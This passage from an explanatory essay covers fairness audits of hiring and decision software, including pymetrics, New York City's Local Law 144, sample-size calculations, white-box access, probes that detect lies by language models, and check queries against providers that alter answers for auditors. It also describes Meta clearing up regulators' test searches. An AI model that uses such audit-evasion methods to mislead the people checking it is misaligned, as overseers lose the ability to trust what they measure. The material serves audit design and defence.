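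Others tried to change the law. Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, including software, even if nothing is copied unlawfully. Every three years the US Copyright Office recommends exceptions. One already protected security researchers, and supporters of AI research asked for another to cover tests for bias and similar harms. The Justice Department wrote in favour of protecting such work.

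In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against the exception to section 1201, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The office accepted that the research was valuable but found that section 1201 did not cause most of the obstacles researchers described, which included closed accounts, query limits and restrictive terms of service. An exception would not oblige a company to reopen an account, for example. The decision also gave researchers some comfort by suggesting that entering unusual prompts into a chatbot often does not break a digital lock.

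That left outside testers relying on voluntary promises from companies. In January 2026 HackerOne, the platform that had hosted Twitter's bias bounty, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its client companies can adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it and waive any conflicting terms of service. The promise covers only systems the company controls. If an employer adopts it but rents its hiring software from another firm, that firm can still sue researchers or close their accounts.

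## Audits required by law or paid for by the vendor: hiring, 2021 to 2026

Auditors need a safe harbour less when a company invites them in or a law requires the audit. Both have happened with hiring software. The vendor pymetrics paid academics to inspect its code in 2020, and later gave other researchers four years of records from real applications. New York City made audits of such software compulsory.

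### An audit at the company's invitation

The computer scientists Wilson and Mislove, who had gone to court over testing hiring sites with invented job seekers, were two of the four auditors of pymetrics. Their employer, Northeastern University in Boston, signed a contract with the company in March 2020, the month of the court's ruling. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that theirs might be the first publicly documented fairness audit by outsiders that a private company had agreed to.

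People who applied to a pymetrics client played twelve short online games, drawn from psychological research, that recorded, for example, how readily they took risks. For each job, pymetrics collected the game results of 50 to 100 of the client's best current employees and trained a model to distinguish those employees from a sample of other players. The model scored applicants on how closely they resembled the employees, and pymetrics usually marked the lower half "not recommended".

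A model like this can learn bias from the client. If the best current employees are mostly white men, the model may treat any habit of play more common among white men as a sign of talent. Pymetrics therefore tested each model before release on past players, typically more than 10,000, who had stated their sex and race. It promised to release only models that gave every group an impact ratio (its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group) above 0.8.

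In the summer of 2020 the Northeastern team checked whether the company's code kept this promise. Their white-box access included the source code, internal documents, the working files from seven finished client projects and the full data for one of those projects. They confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly for men, women and five racial and ethnic groups, and that it did not use race or sex to train the models.

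The auditors then tried to cheat the way a client might to get a biased model approved. A client could, for example, have one person play the games 50 times and submit the results as those of 50 employees. Whatever doctored data the auditors entered, the program either produced a model that passed the fairness test or stopped. But the software did not prevent a pymetrics employee from uploading an untested model. For that, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

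The auditors also looked at how the program filled in missing results, for instance when a player had skipped a game. The program used the median of all players, although racial groups differed both in how many results were missing and in how they played. Other ways of filling the gaps produced much the same impact ratios.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, but they had agreed in advance not to challenge the four-fifths rule as a measure of fairness and not to test combined groups such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games could identify good employees, so a program that recommended people at random would have passed the same fairness test.

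The auditors also checked only the test that pymetrics ran on past players before it released a model. The company said it retested released models on actual applicants, but the audit did not cover those tests. The auditors warned that past players might not resemble the applicants for a particular job.

Taking money from the company they were auditing threatened the auditors' independence, so they took several precautions. The company paid before it saw any findings, and the money went to the university as a grant rather than to the auditors. The company did not know which tests they would run. They could publish bad results after giving it 30 days to fix the problem, a rule they took from security research. They also put the contract and budget online. They argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do audits.

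Other details left room for doubt about the audit's independence. Four of the eight people who wrote the published paper worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors' own report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, omits a section on how the company trained its models, which Wilson, Mislove and colleagues removed at the company's request. Lam and colleagues, who perform audits commercially, cite the study as an example of an audit "without safeguards against conflicts of interest". That goes too far, because payment in advance is a safeguard, though it only stops the company from paying for a particular result. The company still had a say in what the auditors would examine, and auditors who hope for more such work have a reason to accept a client's limits.

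### What New York City's law measures

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* reviewed early hiring audits and the incentives behind them. It concluded that auditing alone would not make companies accountable, and called for specific standards and a regulator to enforce them. New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms when Local Law 144, passed in 2021, took effect.

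New York City's law lets employers use certain software to hire or promote people only if the software has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees. DCWP began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The law requires an "independent" auditor, but the employer or the software's vendor engages that auditor, so these are commissioned audits.

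According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), if the software decides who goes forward, the auditor has to calculate and report each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The groups are the sexes, the racial and ethnic categories used in federal employment statistics, and combinations of the two. If the software gives scores instead, the auditor treats the share of each group that scored above the median as that group's selection rate.

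The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, though other discrimination laws would still apply. The law also doesn't require a significance test or figures for age, disability or pregnancy.

An impact ratio based on the median can also miss a gap among the top scorers. Suppose a program scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 14 men and 6 women, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.43, but the published figure would still be 0.92.

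Missing data can matter even more. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advanced, an impact ratio of 0.9, but another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and 40 of them advanced. If those 40 were all men and the 60 who did not advance were all women, the true selection rates would be 64 percent for men and 28 percent for women, a ratio of 0.44. The reverse would put men far behind women. The true rates are probably somewhere between these extremes, but readers cannot tell where from the published ratio. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data in the New York audits, they found that many of the tools could be violating the four-fifths rule.

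The rules leave much else to the auditor. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), note that an audit may omit some past data, such as a particular period, as long as it discloses the choice. The rules also don't settle how the auditor gets access to the software. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out audits under the law, recommend that the auditor verify tests the client has already run, arguing that auditors can judge someone else's test more impartially than their own. But the auditor then depends on the client's figures, as the consulting firm Guidehouse did when it checked Meta's advertising system.

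### How many employers complied

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires. Of these employers, 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to candidates.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, which covers only software whose output decides the matter alone, counts for more than any other factor or overrides a conclusion reached on other grounds. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that companies essentially decide for themselves whether their software does any of these things. An employer whose managers give the score no more weight than an interview does not have to publish anything. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such software, believes that the law does not cover it or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

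Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. Auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the study, industry lobbying had also shaped the law's definition of the software it covers.

The results that employers did publish looked good. Wright and colleagues found 13 different audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96 percent of which were above 0.8. But an employer with a bad result has good reason to drop the software or decide that the law does not apply, so the published results are probably better than the unpublished ones.

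Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, searched for every audit published by early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because they knew of no central list kept by the city and employers put the reports in different parts of their websites. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 percent of the 500 largest US companies. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one, so job applicants could no longer compare the two.

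In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

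DCWP mostly waited for complaints, but operators at the city's helpline misrouted 75 percent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about hiring software. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they deter few employers if the city seldom detects violations. DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. In 2026 the New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* required a study of how such software affects employees.

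### Four million applications, one position at a time

An audit under Local Law 144 can combine the records of many employers that use the same vendor. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) showed how much combining them can conceal. It draws on the records of 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people made to 1,746 pymetrics positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The records included each applicant's score and recommendation and, where the applicant had stated them, race and sex.

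The researchers had a contract with pymetrics, so their audit was not independent in the strictest sense. The company could read the paper 30 days before publication, remove confidential information, and start fixing problems and have the paper mention this, but it could not change or block the findings. The researchers could not share the data, so nobody else can use the same records to check their results.

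Together, the company's models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, above four-fifths. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a pooled analysis with a similar result. But US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately, because it is meant to identify an employer that discriminates.

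Bommasani and colleagues therefore repeated the test for each position. They counted a position as having adverse impact, the legal term for a disproportionate effect on one group, if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Because they tested hundreds of positions, they used a stricter significance threshold to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5 percent.

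Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, 82, or 10.62 percent, showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Without the stricter threshold, the number would have been 136. The 82 positions received 25.87 percent of all applications from Black applicants. Their share of applications is larger than their share of positions partly because a gap is easier to detect where many people apply. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, 5.32 percent of positions showed adverse impact, and these received 14.74 percent of all applications from Asian applicants.

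An invented example with two positions shows how pooling hides such a gap.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 | 4.0 |
| Position B | 480 of 800 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both together | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.93 | 1.8 |

Position A fails the four-fifths rule, and chance would almost never produce so large a gap. Position B has four times as many applicants and the same selection rate for both groups, so pooling the two positions raises the ratio to 0.93 and the gap is no longer statistically significant. The pooled result does not show that 40 more Black applicants to Position A would have gone forward at the white rate.

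Pooling results across positions can reverse a gap. Suppose one position recommends 80 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants, and another recommends 40 and 30 percent. Both have an impact ratio of 0.75. If 800 of 1,000 Black applicants apply to the easier position but only 300 of 1,000 white applicants do, the pooled rates are 54 percent for Black applicants and 52 percent for white applicants. Pooling can also produce a gap that exists at no single position, if Black applicants apply more often to jobs with low recommendation rates. A pooled figure therefore can't establish whether a vendor's tool recommends Black and white applicants for the same position at different rates.

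The city's guidance for Local Law 144 includes an example in which a vendor collects data from several employers and gives them to an auditor. Bommasani and colleagues read it as merging all the data before calculating the ratios. An auditor who merged the pymetrics records this way could have published the 0.90 and met the law's requirements.

These findings are consistent with the 2020 audit, in which Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the code tested each model on past players. Bommasani and colleagues measured the models' effects on applicants. Wilson and colleagues had warned of this gap, saying that past players might not resemble applicants. The company said it withdrew models that failed its later checks, so the four years of records may include some it went on to replace.

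The first auditors had also agreed not to look at combinations of race and sex. When Bommasani and colleagues did, they found that 43.84 percent of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

### Rejected everywhere

Each applicant had one anonymous identity in the records across all 156 employers. Bommasani and colleagues could therefore also count the people whom the software had rejected for every position they applied for, which no single employer could have done.

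Of those who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. If four employers each independently rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, the average here, all four would reject about 3 percent of people. The researchers made their own comparison using the actual positions' rejection rates, and also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce. One reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for any application in the next 330 days, so someone who played badly, or just unusually, took the same results to each employer.

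Only 522 people in the records applied to exactly ten positions, and 4 percent of them, about 20 people, got no recommendation.

Bommasani and colleagues compared this pattern with Kline and colleagues' résumé experiment, where rejections by different companies looked independent of each other. But Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas some real applicants would do badly with any four employers, regardless of whose software they used. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the pattern comes from the employers sharing a vendor.

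At the researchers' request, pymetrics also ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Each applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. In a simulation where people applied more widely than they really had, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below one in a thousand, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. An impact ratio would show none of this, because the people rejected everywhere need not belong to any protected group.

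### What the pymetrics records leave out

About 60 percent of applicants in the records did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have underestimated the harm, because many positions had too few applicants of known race to test, and many of the people affected are missing from the count. That expectation is reasonable for the number of positions and people affected. But the true impact ratio at any one position could be higher or lower than the measured one if applicants who did not state their race fared differently from those who did.

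The researchers also had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted success at work, so they could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers as well. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. The legal standard is also uncertain, since a 2025 presidential order put the theory of liability for unequal effects under scrutiny.

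The study covered one vendor, whose games may differ from software that reads résumés, and the researchers did not see the employers' final decisions. They assumed that a candidate without a recommendation was very likely to be rejected, because a position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to read.

### Following candidates through an employment agency

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited a whole hiring process, including the steps that people carry out. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, assigns an employer's vacancy to a staff member, who turns it into search terms, searches the commercial platform TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and sends the employer a shortlist. The audit divided this process into seven stages and covered about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

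Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates for different kinds of job were less even.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
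| Paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

The gaps were in the better-paid and full-time jobs. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the model's output alone, like those under Local Law 144, would have looked only at the overall figures and found the system fair. But the table is better evidence against pooling results than against testing models. It breaks down the results of the whole process, and Galdón-Clavell had no model to test because neither the agency nor the auditors had access to the matching rules.

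Other findings do show what a test of the software would miss. In property and architecture, women were 27.0 percent of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6 percent of those shortlisted. Staff drew up the shortlists after the platform returned its results, so an auditor who examined only those results would have missed the drop. In healthcare, women's share rose by 4.9 percentage points at the same step. The platform also let staff filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency kept no record of whether they used those filters, which search terms they entered or why they left someone out.

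The audit could not establish what caused the gaps. The data did not include candidates' skills or experience, and 24 percent of records omitted the person's sex. The agency did not systematically collect what happened after it sent a shortlist, so even the near-equal hiring figures are uncertain. People aged 55 and over were 15.6 percent of the city's labour force, but none appeared in the data. The agency may have failed to reach them or screened them out, or someone may have cut them from the dataset.

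The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also changed over time, shrinking from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while both rates roughly halved. A single audit would therefore have found a large or a small gap, depending on the year. For this reason, Galdón-Clavell wants employers to monitor their hiring continuously, with help from outside evaluators. The proposal is a sensible response to the evidence, but Galdón-Clavell has a stake in it as the founder of Eticas.ai, an auditing company. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that the company built to help employers comply with Local Law 144.

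### Europe's rules for hiring software

The EU's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, make human oversight possible and monitor how the software performs after release. They will also have to assess it before it goes on sale, but they can do this without an outside auditor.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply to hiring software from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028.

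Even then, the provider may not have the data to find the gaps that appeared in Barcelona. The company that makes a system must monitor it after release, but the employer or agency that uses it holds most of the records of who applied, whom the staff passed over and who was shortlisted. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies settle access to such information before they buy a system.

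## How much can be learned by querying a system from outside, 2022 to 2026

The audits of pymetrics and of Barcelona's employment agency relied on records the organisations had agreed to share. An auditor with only black-box access has no such records, but can partly calculate, before sending the first query, how much the system's answers can reveal.

### How many cases an audit needs

A significance test limits false alarms, but an audit can also miss a gap that exists. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, found that auditors had little guidance on how much data this takes. For two groups of equal size, the number of cases needed in each is roughly

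n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the selection rate and d is the gap the auditor wants to detect. The 1.96 is the usual significance threshold, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that gives 80 percent power. With selection rates near 50 percent, detecting a 5-point gap takes 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 cases per group. Detecting a 1-point gap takes about 39,000.

Unequal group sizes make this harder. If one group makes up a tenth of the sample, detecting the 5-point gap takes about 8,700 cases in total instead of 3,140. Adding cases from the large group hardly helps, because the small group's rate remains uncertain.

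Comparing error rates usually takes even more cases, because only some of them count. An auditor measuring how often a medical model misses ill patients, for example, can use only the patients who were ill. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing models that predict patients' risks, estimates that detecting a 5-point gap requires roughly 8,000 patients per group. None of the 78 patient groups in its tests was that large. The median group had 308 patients, and the group of uninsured Black patients had 30.

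*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows that some groups are too small for a statistical test to detect discrimination against them. Suppose a lender rejects 80 percent of all applicants, and rejects all ten members of one group. Chance alone would produce that result 11 percent of the time, so it would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. The group would need at least 14 members for total rejection to be significant, or 59 if the lender rejected 95 percent of applicants overall.

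An auditor who makes many comparisons needs a stricter significance threshold, and therefore more data. Comparing every pair among ten groups takes 45 comparisons and requires about twice as many cases per group as a single comparison would.

Auditors also often have to guess people's race or sex from their names or addresses. If a tenth of the people assigned to each group actually belong to the other, a true gap of 5 percentage points in selection rates appears as 4, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many cases. The table gives the approximate number of cases needed per group when selection rates are near 50 percent.

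| Gap to detect | One comparison | 45 comparisons | One comparison, a tenth of each group mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 840 | 610 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,400 | 2,450 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 21,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 84,000 | 61,000 |

The last column assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to how the system treats people. If the system treats mislabelled people differently, the measured gap could be too small or too large, and more data would not correct it.

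### What a larger sample does not fix

An audit needs inputs that resemble those the system handles in real use, and a large sample does not make up for unrepresentative ones. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) that suitable inputs are hard to get. Patient records and job applications are confidential, and public datasets may not represent the people the system serves. Invented inputs avoid the privacy problem, but an audit using them would have missed the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in real patients' records.

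The system may also change during the audit. At one query every ten seconds, the 78,000 queries needed to detect a 1-point gap would take nine days. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm changed without notice.

If an update halfway through an audit closes a 10-point gap, the auditor will measure a gap of about 5 points, which was not true of the system before or after the update. If the auditor tested all the men first and then all the women, an update could make a gap appear where none existed. Alternating between men and women prevents this, and repeating a few fixed queries throughout the audit can reveal that something has changed.

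### The case for looking inside

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that some problems would remain even if auditors could send unlimited queries. A modern AI system accepts far too many inputs to test them all, so auditors must guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. They also can't separate the model from any filters the provider has put around it. If a chatbot refuses an abusive request, the model may have declined it or a filter may have blocked it, and a customer who uses the model without the filter needs to know which.

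With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to the user's politics. The auditor can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users from outside, but may never ask about the topic on which the answers differ. An auditor with access to the model's internals can check whether its activations contain any trace of the user's politics. If they contain none, the model cannot be tailoring its answers to them. In practice, the auditor learns only that one program failed to find a trace, and a better program might find one.

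Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. Such access mattered in Rotterdam, where the reporters needed the code to discover that the welfare-fraud software ignored what caseworkers had written.

Companies worry that wider access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run tests on a company's servers without being able to copy the model, or could work on the company's premises, as international nuclear inspectors do. Three of the researchers worked for Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, so they had a professional interest in wider access.

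The strongest claim by Casper and colleagues is that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. This is true, but an auditor can learn a lot with a fairly modest assumption. If an auditor draws 1,000 queries at random from real use and finds no failures, they can be 95 percent confident that the system fails in less than about 0.3 percent of real use. This test reveals little about rare inputs or deliberate misuse, which are the main concern of Casper and colleagues, but a discrimination audit usually examines ordinary use.

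Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. Queries provide evidence about the particular system under audit, and the same test works on any type of model. They say the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the provider gives auditors the same answers as everyone else.

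### Trading access against data

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to do an auditor's job on three tasks. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it had, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

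The first task was to estimate a demographic parity gap. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and gave them gaps of different sizes. Each probe received the answers to between 4 and 100 queries. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, except for the smaller probes. Enlarging the probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, while access to the classifier's internal layers reduced it by only 1 to 3.

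That makes sense, because the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs, which a black-box auditor already sees. The experiment also used much smaller samples than those in the table above. With 100 queries, or 50 per group, an auditor who subtracted one group's selection rate from the other's would typically be off by about 8 percentage points when rates are near 50 percent. With thousands of queries, that error would shrink, and internal access could improve the estimate even less.

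The second task tested whether a probe could detect when a reported answer belonged to a different input from the one queried. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random altered answer as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the classifier's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, the score rose by 0.08 with access to the number behind each answer, and by another 0.11 with access to all the internal layers. Access was decisive on this task, but an average score of about 0.69 still leaves many altered answers undetected.

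The third task was to detect lies told by four openly available language models. A probe that used only the model's outputs scored 0.90 on average when trained on 3,000 examples. A probe that also used one internal layer scored 0.92 with just 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Using more layers barely improved the scores.

The training examples lost most of their usefulness when the lies were of a different type. Probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. For two of the models, they did no better than guessing on one new type. More access sometimes made the results worse, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the original lies. Auditors seldom know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so the lower figures are a better guide to what such a tool could do.

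The results therefore support Casper and colleagues on hidden behaviour but not on simple gaps between groups. For audits like those under New York City's hiring law, a regulator would gain more by giving auditors realistic data than by giving them the model's weights. However, Goyal and colleagues tested fairness only on small classifiers with five inputs, and did not test access to training data or documentation.

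### Changing gender inside the model

An average gap also depends on how the auditor signals a person's group. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) compared two ways of doing this with language models making hypothetical decisions about credit, university admissions, criminal trials and medical questions.

For the black-box credit test, they wrote "male" or "female" into 1,000 loan applicants' profiles and compared the model's estimates of who was a bad risk. For the white-box test, they left gender out of the profiles and found a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to gender, by comparing how the model processed texts with strongly masculine and feminine language. They then pushed the activations along it and recorded how the credit decision changed.

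For Llama 3.1, the black-box test found a gap of less than 1 percentage point between profiles labelled male and female. The white-box test found that the model's estimates of bad risk changed by about 5 points, to men's disadvantage, but this figure measures how fast the decision changes as the researchers push the model harder. An applicant's real profile might never push it that far.

Cyberey and colleagues checked this by returning to black-box testing and giving the applicants first names instead of a stated gender. When they used only names given exclusively to one sex in US birth records, the gap was 4.3 points, close to the white-box figure. When they also included names common to both sexes, the gap fell to 0.5 points. The white-box test had therefore found a real effect, which a black-box auditor could also have found with better-chosen inputs.

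For criminal trials, the result reversed depending on how the prompt signaled race. A model trained on legal texts convicted defendants who spoke in African American dialect about 3 percentage points more often than those who spoke in mainstream white English. When the prompt described the defendant as Black or white, the model convicted Black defendants about 15 points less often than white ones. Cyberey and colleagues take such reversals as evidence that black-box tests are unreliable. But the model may treat a dialect and a racial label differently, in which case both results are valid and an auditor should report both.

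The white-box figures varied less, and for the admissions and medical decisions both methods mostly found gaps below 1 point. But the legal model's sensitivity to race fell from about 20 points to 5 when the researchers derived the steering vector from a different set of texts. The white-box method also assumes that a model represents race or gender as a single direction, which may not be true of every model.

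### Searches that Meta repeated

A provider that recognises an auditor's queries can answer them differently from everyone else's. According to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2025), something similar happened to regulators in Japan.

In 2024, Japanese regulators were looking for scams in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta feared that Japan would make it check every advertiser's identity. Internal documents reviewed by Reuters show that Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for when looking for scams. They repeated those searches and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. The stated aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

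Within a few months, Meta's staff were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent member of parliament praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the identity checks. Meta then adopted the tactic in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said there was nothing misleading about this, because the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. The removals protected users from those scams. But the regulators were using their searches to sample everything on the platform, and the sample stopped being representative once Meta cleaned up the results of those specific searches. A scam that used other words could have stayed up without affecting the regulators' count. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found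 that Meta's handling of scam advertisements broke the Digital Services Act, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta could face a large fine.

### Check queries with known answers

An auditor can guard against a provider altering its system's answers for the audit by including some queries that the system has already answered. The auditor might collect those earlier answers by using the public service as an ordinary customer, or by asking other people to do so. If the system answers differently during the audit, the auditor has reason to suspect manipulation.

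Godinot and colleagues calculate how well this works. Suppose an audit contains n queries, of which k are checks, and the provider alters m of the n answers. Let q be the probability that the provider does not recognise a check query as one. Each check then has a probability of qm/n of catching an altered answer, and all k checks miss with a probability of (1 − qm/n)^k. So the chance of catching the provider is

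1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

If a provider alters two answers in an audit of 400 queries with 50 checks, none of which it recognises, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22 percent. If it alters 40, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99 percent. The table shows how the chance of detection depends on the number of checks.

| Altered answers out of 400 | 5 checks | 20 checks | 50 checks |
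|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 10 | 12% | 40% | 72% |
| 40 | 41% | 88% | 99% |

With two groups of 200 people, each altered answer changes the measured gap by half a percentage point. Altering two answers can therefore hide only one point of the gap, while altering 40 can hide 20. The audit's margin of error is about 10 points, so a one-point change matters only if a regulator uses a fixed threshold to decide who passes. The checks are likely to miss small deceptions but detect the large ones, which would do the most harm.

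Queries with known answers become less effective if the provider can recognise them. If it recognises half, the chance of detecting tampering falls to 92 percent when 40 answers are altered and to 12 percent when two are. A mismatch does not prove deception, because the provider may have updated the system since the auditor collected the known answers. Collecting them during the audit reduces that risk.

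An auditor who uses check queries, whose answers are already known, can detect altered answers with black-box access alone. Goyal and colleagues found that auditors need internal access to do this, but their probes had no known answers for comparison.

### Concealing the audit set

Godinot and colleagues propose going further by hiding which queries the audit uses. The auditor and the provider first agree on a large set of inputs. The provider records its answer to each one and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, so it can't change them later without the auditor noticing. The auditor then retrieves a random sample of the answers using private information retrieval, a technique that prevents the provider from learning which ones the auditor took.

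The provider therefore can't adjust its answers to suit the sample. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of the same size, which should make companies less reluctant to agree. The method takes about a tenth of a second to retrieve one answer from a one-gigabyte database.

Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance that an auditor with 50 check queries would catch a provider that wanted to hide half of its gap.

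| Data and groups | Ordinary audit | Concealed audit set |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

In the hate speech data, the smaller group made up only 8 percent of the inputs. A provider can change the rate for such a small group by altering only a few answers, so concealing the sample barely helps the auditor. An auditor could do better by sampling equal numbers from each group.

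The size of the improvement in the other rows depends on how much risk of failing the provider accepts. In these calculations, the provider wants to be as sure as possible of passing the concealed audit, so it removes its whole gap from the large set. In an ordinary audit it removes only half, which is why the chance of catching it roughly doubles at first. The method would improve detection less against a provider that accepted more risk.

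Concealment also does not protect people outside the agreed set. The provider knows every input in the set, so it could answer all of them fairly and treat everyone else as before. The audit needs the provider's cooperation, so a regulator would probably have to require it, because a newspaper or university group could not impose it on an unwilling company.

### Pooling real users' queries

Independent auditors can instead use ordinary traffic as their queries, so that the audit doesn't stand out. The browser extensions that recorded volunteers' Facebook and Instagram feeds did this by capturing the platforms' responses to real users. Biswas and colleagues propose a similar method for language models that make decisions about people, in which several organisations, such as hospitals or employers, would each send the model their own real cases and share only the results.

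Each organisation tells the others how many people from each of two groups it asked about and how many in each group got the favourable decision. The organisations add up these counts and calculate the gap between the groups from the totals, so no patient's record or job application leaves the organisation that holds it. Pooling hid gaps in the pymetrics records because each position had its own model, but these organisations all query the same model.

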